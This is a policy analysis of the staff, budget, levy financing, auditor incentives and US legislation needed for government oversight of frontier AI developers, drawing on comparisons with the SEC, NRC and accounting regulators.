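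The complaints about Madoff look obvious in hindsight, but SEC staff read them among many others, some of which were presumably nonsense. Still, the staff caught Madoff in contradictions at the time and didn't pursue them, so hindsight explains only part of why the failure looks so bad. New York's comparison is less affected by hindsight because the state auditors reviewed the same companies as the city and didn't start from a known disaster.

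The evidence that the more successful authorities were effective is also thin. The Commission's fine doesn't show that X's users are better protected. American nuclear plants have had few serious accidents, but their design, their operators and the rest of the NRC's work also contribute to that record. The NRC's successes are hard to see because the repairs its inspectors prompt rarely make the news.

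AI regulators will often have fewer outside records to check. The SEC could have exposed Madoff by writing to the institutions that keep records of real trades, but there may be no outside record of whether an AI developer assessed a risk.

None of these authorities regulated a product that changes as fast as an AI model. The FAA had years to study the 737 MAX before it entered service, and a reactor stays in place for decades. X was still using its checkmark when the Commission ruled on it two years after opening its investigation. Anthropic, by contrast, released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 and Fable 5.1 in September.

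## What would it take to build the capacity?

A regulator with 160 employees, computing power for its own tests and money for outside experts might cost about €50 million a year. Developers with combined revenue of €100 billion could cover that with a 0.05% levy on revenue. Raising the money is easier than hiring the engineers, keeping them independent of the companies they supervise, and writing laws that still work when half the posts are empty. In the United States, a draft bill of June 2026 would have authorised $100 million a year for this work. The version introduced in July would give a new office most of the duties but no budget.

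### Pay, secondments and outside experts

Higher pay would reduce the most obvious obstacle to hiring. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan's discussion draft, the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, would let the Commerce Secretary pay technical experts at the US testing centre up to the vice president's salary, a little under $300,000. Paying 40 engineers €300,000 each instead of €150,000 would cost the EU's AI Office another €6 million a year. Engineers could still earn several times as much at a leading developer, but fewer would have to refuse the job because the salary wouldn't cover their mortgage. The European Parliament and the member states would first have to change the EU's staff rules, and lawyers on the ordinary pay scale might resent the difference.

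Job security matters too. The American draft would close the centre three years after becoming law, which makes its jobs unattractive to people who would have to leave permanent ones. A narrower text from June, the *AI Security and Innovation Act*, would give the centre five years but limit the special pay to 15 people.

Regulators can get engineers faster through secondments, in which a university or another country's testing institute lends an engineer for a year and the regulator pays her salary. The *AI Security and Innovation Act* would allow such exchanges with similar institutes abroad, except in countries the US classes as adversaries. But the Commission's case against X took two years, so an engineer on a one-year loan would probably leave before a case ended. Secondees are better suited to designing tests than to giving evidence about them. An engineer lent by a developer would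 know the most about frontier models, but she couldn't investigate her employer and would return there knowing how the regulator tests models.

The EU also has a scientific panel of 60 independent experts, who support national authorities as well as the AI Office, according to Verdict. Under the AI Act, members must be independent of AI providers and publicly declare their interests. The panel can help when the Office needs a virologist for two weeks, but it can't replace permanent staff. If each expert gave 20 days a year, the panel would supply 1,200 days, about as much as five or six full-time employees. At an assumed €1,000 a day, that would cost €1.2 million. The independence rules also shrink the pool of candidates, because many academics who understand frontier models have taken grants, computing credits or jobs from the companies that build them.

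### An illustrative budget

A regulator employing 160 people at an average cost of €150,000 each, including pensions and other overheads, would spend €24 million a year on staff. Renting 1,000 H100 chips around the clock at €2 an hour each would add €17.5 million. Another €5 million for secure premises and €3.5 million for outside experts, travel and translation would bring the total to €50 million a year.

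levy rate = regulator's annual cost ÷ combined revenue of the supervised companies

| Assumptions | Staff cost | Other costs | Total | Levy if combined revenue is €20 billion | Levy at €100 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 160 staff, nothing else | €24 million | None | €24 million | 0.12% | 0.02% |
| 160 staff with computing, premises and experts | €24 million | €26 million | €50 million | 0.25% | 0.05% |
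| The same, but half the staff cost €400,000 each | €44 million | €26 million | €70 million | 0.35% | 0.07% |
| 400 staff, half of them at €400,000, and three times the other costs | €110 million | €78 million | €188 million | 0.94% | 0.19% |

Even the most expensive version costs less than 1% of worldwide revenue. If the levy applied only to EU sales, and those were a fifth of the total, every rate would be five times as high. With worldwide revenue of €100 billion, the 160-person regulator would then need a levy of 0.25% on EU sales.

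How governments divide the bill matters more to small companies. If six developers split €50 million equally, each would pay €8.3 million. For a company with a turnover of €50 million, that is 17% of turnover, whereas a levy of 0.05% of turnover would cost it only €25,000.

The Digital Services Act already lets the Commission charge the largest platforms for supervising them, up to 0.05% of their worldwide annual net income. A cap based on profit would work badly for AI, because a developer can have billions in revenue and still make a loss. The method for calculating the fee also has to be set out in the right kind of legal act. In 2025 the EU's General Court annulled the fees for Meta and TikTok because the Commission had used the wrong one.

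A levy protects a regulator from a hostile finance ministry but can make it dependent on the companies that pay it. If one developer pays half the bill, officials may hesitate to issue an order that would cut that developer's sales. Legislators can reduce this risk by fixing the total in advance and collecting any shortfall from the other companies or the public budget. Under the Great American AI Act draft, fees from large developers and auditors would go into a separate Treasury account, which the centre's director could spend without asking Congress again. The draft would cap the fees at the centre's costs.

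### Computing, report formats and shared tests

A regulator with rented chips can run open-weight models, and closed ones if the developer hands over the weights. The €17.5 million in the budget would pay for a lot of testing, but it could easily be wasted if the regulator has no engineers to use the chips, because the rent is the same when they sit idle. It would be wiser to start with 100 chips and rent more as evaluations begin.

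Standard formats are much cheaper. They help regulators receive and check reports, because software can reject a form with a missing field, compare two reports from the same company and recalculate training compute from the number of parameters and tokens. Obernolte and Trahan's later U.S. House bill, the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), would require machine-readable summaries of new models to make companies' claims easier to verify.

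But the form has to ask for the right facts. The bill gives developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident after learning enough to reasonably believe it has happened. The report must include the date of the incident but doesn't have to include the date the developer learned of it. Software couldn't check whether a report was late unless the new office required that second date by regulation. Automatic checks also wouldn't catch a company that entered the same false token count in every form.

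Shared testing would save the most engineering time. Suppose the EU and the UK each tested the same 12 models a year, at 40 person-months per model, the low end of Stein and colleagues' estimate. Together they would use 960 person-months. If they split the models and spent an extra 10% on coordination, they would need 528, which would free 36 people for a year.

Sharing has its own risks. If two countries rely on the same test, neither will catch the problems it misses, so they should repeat a few evaluations separately. Shared results may also be unusable in court. The *AI Security and Innovation Act* would bar federal, state, local and tribal governments from using information that a company gave the centre to regulate that company. The ban does not mention foreign governments. A finding might therefore be more useful to a regulator in Europe than to one in California, if the centre could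 lawfully pass it on.

### Private auditors instead of public staff

Private auditors can hire quickly, pay market salaries and specialise. *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, a Washington Examiner article by a member of the non-profit Fathom, says state transparency laws still leave developers "grading their own homework" and argues for independent verification organisations that would test the products themselves. Fathom developed this idea and promotes it to legislators, so it has a stake in the argument, though it says it takes no money from companies, including AI developers.

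California has considered two ways to organise such a market. In its original 2025 version, Senate bill SB 813 would have let the attorney general approve private bodies to certify AI models, and a developer with a certificate would have gained a defence against some lawsuits over injury or property damage. That defence might attract developers, but a weak certificate would then protect a careless company from the people it harmed. Assembly bill AB 1405, as debated in 2025, would have required AI auditors to enrol in a public register and given people a way to report misconduct. The state could use the register to identify auditors, but not to judge the quality of their audits. Both were proposals, and any bill the legislature had not passed lapsed when its two-year session ended on 30 November 2026.

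A regulator that relies on auditors still needs public engineers to check their work. If auditors tested 12 models a year and public engineers repeated a tenth of each test, the repeats would take 4 to 40 full-time staff, based on Stein and colleagues' figures. Judging the evidence would take another 3 to 20. The regulator would therefore need 7 to 60 people for this work, compared with 43 to 420 if it did everything itself.

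Experience in accounting suggests that supervising AI auditors properly could be expensive and difficult. After the Enron and WorldCom frauds, Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board in 2002 to inspect the auditors of listed companies. By 2025 it had a budget of about $400 million. In 46% of the audits it inspected in 2023, the auditors had not gathered enough evidence for at least part of their opinion. The inspectors pick riskier audits, so the average audit is probably better. But these auditors work with decades-old rules and methods, which AI auditors lack.

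### When the audited company pays

Suppose a developer pays an auditor €5 million a year and would normally keep the auditor for another five years. If an honest but harsh report makes the auditor 40 percentage points more likely to lose the client, its expected loss is 0.4 × €25 million, or €10 million. If the auditor's licence is worth €50 million, a lenient report must raise its chance of losing the licence by more than 20 percentage points before the honest report is the more profitable choice. A regulator that rarely reads the reports can't create a risk that large.

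The FRONTIER Act tries to deal with this. The largest developers would have to retain a licensed verifier, which would report to the government and the company at the same time, at least every six months, so the company couldn't soften a report before officials saw it. The government could demand an extra assessment to reproduce a result. For the separate yearly audit of whether a developer followed its safety framework, the bill forbids payment that depends on the findings and bars the auditor and the developer from having a financial interest in each other.

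A verifier would also lose its licence if models it had verified turned out to be inadequately protected, unless it had identified the weakness and recommended adequate repairs, and the failure occurred because the developer didn't make them. This rule would punish leniency, but it could also lead nervous verifiers to report every weakness they can think of, leaving officials to find the few that matter.

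The bill would protect licensed verifiers from nearly all lawsuits over a catastrophe, except for wilful misconduct that caused death or serious injury. Few firms would enter the market if one mistake could cost them billions. However, the immunity would leave the regulator to punish ordinary negligence, which it may struggle to do in a small market. If three verifiers serve six developers and the government closes one verifier, two developers may have nobody to assess them. Under the bill, the Government Accountability Office would report each year on whether there are enough verifiers and whether they are independent.

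A simpler solution is for the regulator to choose each auditor and pay it from the levy. The developer would still bear the cost, but it couldn't reward a friendly auditor with another contract. The regulator would need procurement staff and would have to avoid favouring auditors who always agreed with it. A coalition including Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), Consumer Reports and Public Citizen wrote to senators in September, asking them to make audits mandatory and independent, with standards set by the government (ARI, 2026).

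Private auditors also can't do some of the most sensitive work. Representative Josh Gottheimer told MeriTalk that outside testers lack the capacity and security clearances to replace government reviews. A test of whether a model helps design a biological weapon may contain secrets that the government won't give to a contractor.

### Bills before Congress

The sponsors of the Great American AI Act split the draft instead of introducing it as one bill, and eleven bills containing most of it cleared the House Science Committee in July, according to Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*. None had reached the House floor by mid-September. The safety provisions went into the FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte and Trahan introduced on 23 July, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and a combined vote in December. By 18 November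 the bill had 11 co-sponsors from both parties, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026).

| Proposal | Capacity it would create | Power over developers | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act | $100 million a year for 2027 to 2029, special pay, fees to recover costs | Incident reports, licensed auditors, fines up to $1 million per violation per day | Discussion draft; sponsors split it into separate bills |
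| FRONTIER Act | A new Commerce Department office; fees cover only registration | The same kinds of duties, plus emergency orders to suspend a model | Introduced 23 July and referred to committee |
| AI Security and Innovation Act | $20 million a year for 2027 to 2032, up to 15 experts on special pay | None; companies agree to tests | Substitute text from June |
| American AI Security Act | Reviews by the National Security Agency (NSA) | Compulsory review before release | Introduced 10 November and referred to committee |
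| Cybersecurity and AI Board of Investigations Act | A five-member board | Subpoenas, but no regulatory power | Introduced |

The dollar amounts are authorisations, so Congress would still have to appropriate the money. If it appropriated the $100 million and the centre spent half on staff at $250,000 each, the centre could employ 200 people. The $20 million would pay for 40 on the same assumptions.

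The Great American AI Act draft has a flaw that more funding wouldn't fix. It tells the centre to refer matters arising from audits to the attorney general for enforcement, but it also bars any American government from regulating companies with information they provide to the centre. Developers' lawyers would certainly cite that ban in a case based on a referral.

The FRONTIER Act drops that ban but also drops most of the resources. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that the bill creates an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security in a single line of definitions. The post found no authorised budget or special hiring power, although the office would have 180 days to write its main rules. It also notes that the bill is new and its sponsors could still add a budget and hiring power.

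Slow hiring would automatically postpone some duties, because the largest developers wouldn't need a verifier until a year after the office licensed the first one with room for a client. If the bill became law on 1 January 2027 and the office granted its first licence that October, the duty would begin in October 2028, and the first report could arrive as late as spring 2029.

The emergency power, under which the Commerce Secretary could suspend a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk, also creates an odd incentive. If the Secretary has published methods for judging such a risk, officials must first apply them in a technical assessment. An office without engineers could avoid this work by publishing no methods, although its suspension order would then be harder to defend in court.

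In the Senate, Mark Warner introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act with Brian Schatz and Andy Kim, according to PYMNTS's *AI Safety Regulations Gain Momentum in Congress Ahead of Midterms*. Schatz told Grube (2026), in *Schatz Pushes AI Oversight As Tech Goes Rogue*, that he wants Congress to act before something "horrifying" happens. If their effort leads to a permanent AI Safety Board, Congress will have to decide whether the board only investigates or can also give orders. Senator Edward Markey's rival board would only investigate. It would have subpoena power, publish its findings and collect anonymised reports of near misses, according to ExecutiveGov's *Cybersecurity Bill Seeks Independent Cyber Incident Probe*. Its work could strengthen a prosecutor's case, but the board couldn't bring a case itself.

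Senate leaders were also negotiating a bill that would let the Commerce Secretary send government auditors to test companies' products, according to Ya Libnan's *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026). The bill would also stop states from enforcing some of their own AI laws. If states lost that power before the federal government hired its auditors, the country would have less enforcement capacity than before.

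All these bills lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, unless it passes them first. President Trump has suggested he would not sign new AI rules, and overriding a veto would take 67 senators and 290 representatives if everyone votes. Democrats will have 56 senators and at least 259 representatives, according to Lau and colleagues, so they would need 11 Republican senators and up to 31 Republican representatives to override a veto. Rob Wiblin, host of the 80,000 Hours podcast, suggests putting money for CAISSI into bills that a president would find hard to veto, such as the annual defence bill. This could solve the funding problem without settling what powers the centre should have.

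### When the government misses its deadline

Gottheimer's American AI Security Act, introduced with the Republican Mike Lawler, would require developers to give the NSA access to certain powerful models before first releasing them, and again before deploying substantially modified versions. The NSA would look for abilities that could help with cyberattacks or with biological, chemical or radiological weapons. It would have 30 days to finish, with one possible 30-day extension. Developers would generally have to follow the NSA's recommendations before releasing a model, but they could release it without them if the government missed the deadline.

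Staffing therefore determines how many models are reviewed before release. Suppose one team of 50 people can review a model in 30 days, and three developers submit models on the same day. With the extension, the team has time to review two models, finishing on days 30 and 60, and the third developer can then release its model without a review. With half the staff, each review takes 60 days, and two of the three models are released without a review. With a second team of 50, all three reviews finish in time. At $250,000 a person, the second team would cost $12.5 million a year.

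Developers could exploit this by submitting models when reviewers were busiest. An administration that disliked the law could also stop most reviews by leaving posts empty, without asking Congress to repeal it.

The opposite default would block every model until the NSA had finished its review. Understaffing would then delay harmless products, and officials could punish a company by working slowly. As a compromise, the NSA could briefly screen every model first and let developers release on schedule any that raised no concern. The others would have to wait for the full review, and their developers could ask a court to set a final date. Congress should also pause the 30-day period whenever a developer owes the NSA information, since a company could otherwise use up the time by answering slowly.

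### Whom to supervise first

The FRONTIER Act would divide developers into three groups for supervision. Any developer that trains a model with more than 10^26 operations would have to report incidents and publish information about the models it releases. Those with over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years would also need a safety framework and a yearly audit. Only those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending would need a licensed verifier.

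This would let a new office begin with a handful of companies. But a developer must meet both the revenue and spending thresholds to enter the stricter groups, so a laboratory that spent $20 billion on a dangerous model and sold nothing would face only the lightest duties. If it used the model only internally, it wouldn't have to publish the release report. The office could raise the thresholds as technology changed but couldn't lower them.

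A regulator also has to choose between duties. A rough formula is:

priority = harm prevented × chance of proving the case ÷ staff time

Suppose a case about a missing training-data summary would prevent 1 unit of harm, take one person-month and have a 95% chance of success. It scores 0.95 per person-month. A case about agents escaping from tests would take 60 person-months and have a 30% chance of success. If preventing such escapes is worth 500 units, this case scores 2.5 and should come first. If it is worth 100 units, the case scores 0.5 and should wait. Nobody can measure these units precisely, but having to write down estimates would force officials to explain why they had picked the easy case.

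A new authority could sensibly start with software that flags missed deadlines and missing documents, then assign most of its engineers to one serious threat at the few leading developers. It can leave broader testing until it has finished one or two cases. It should build secure storage before it asks anyone for model weights.

### Capture and stolen secrets

Regulators can become too friendly with the companies they supervise, which economists call capture. Even without bribery, an official may come to share a developer's view of what is reasonable if they hope to work there, rely on its engineers to explain its models and meet them every week. The FRONTIER Act could encourage this because it defines protection as acceptable when a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Developers know far more than officials about the expected benefits and have an incentive to estimate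 them generously.

Barring staff from joining a supervised company for a year after they leave the regulator would help, but it would also put off recruits who were already accepting lower pay. The regulator could pay former staff during that year. If ten engineers left annually at €150,000 each, this would cost €1.5 million, or 3% of the illustrative budget. The regulator could also disclose its meetings with companies and have someone outside the case team review decisions to drop a case.

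Confidential data could also be stolen from the regulator. Suppose thieves have a 1% chance each year of stealing the weights of any one developer's model. If the regulator keeps copies from six developers and is just as secure, it roughly doubles the risk to each model, and one break-in would expose all six. The FRONTIER Act would limit access to incident and risk reports to staff who need them, and would let developers impose restrictions, such as allowing documents to be examined only on their premises. The safest approach is for the regulator to hold less data by testing weights where they already are when possible, deleting copies after a case ends, and keeping only the records needed for an appeal. Security clearances and separate networks would take much of the €5 million set aside for secure premises, and the clearances would further slow hiring.

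### Would a larger regulator slow useful work?

Companies can reasonably object that more officials will ask more questions. Industry made such complaints about the Great American AI Act's audits and data-sharing rules, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. Engineers can't improve products or make them safer while they are answering regulators. Delaying a model can lose a company money, and it can also delay a medical treatment that the model might have helped researchers find.

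Whether extra staff cause delay depends on the law they work under. The EU doesn't require approval before a developer releases a general-purpose model, so a larger AI Office wouldn't automatically delay a launch. Under the American AI Security Act, developers have to wait for a review, and more reviewers would usually shorten the wait. A 30-day delay to a product with annual sales of €12 billion postpones about €1 billion in revenue, 20 times the illustrative budget. A developer facing a compulsory review should therefore prefer paying a levy for enough reviewers to waiting longer.

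The objection is more convincing when extra staff produce more paperwork instead of faster decisions. Legislators can test for this by requiring the regulator to publish how long its reviews take, how many questions it asks and how many of the answers it uses. A regulator that asks 1,000 questions and uses 50 of the answers should improve its questions before hiring more people.
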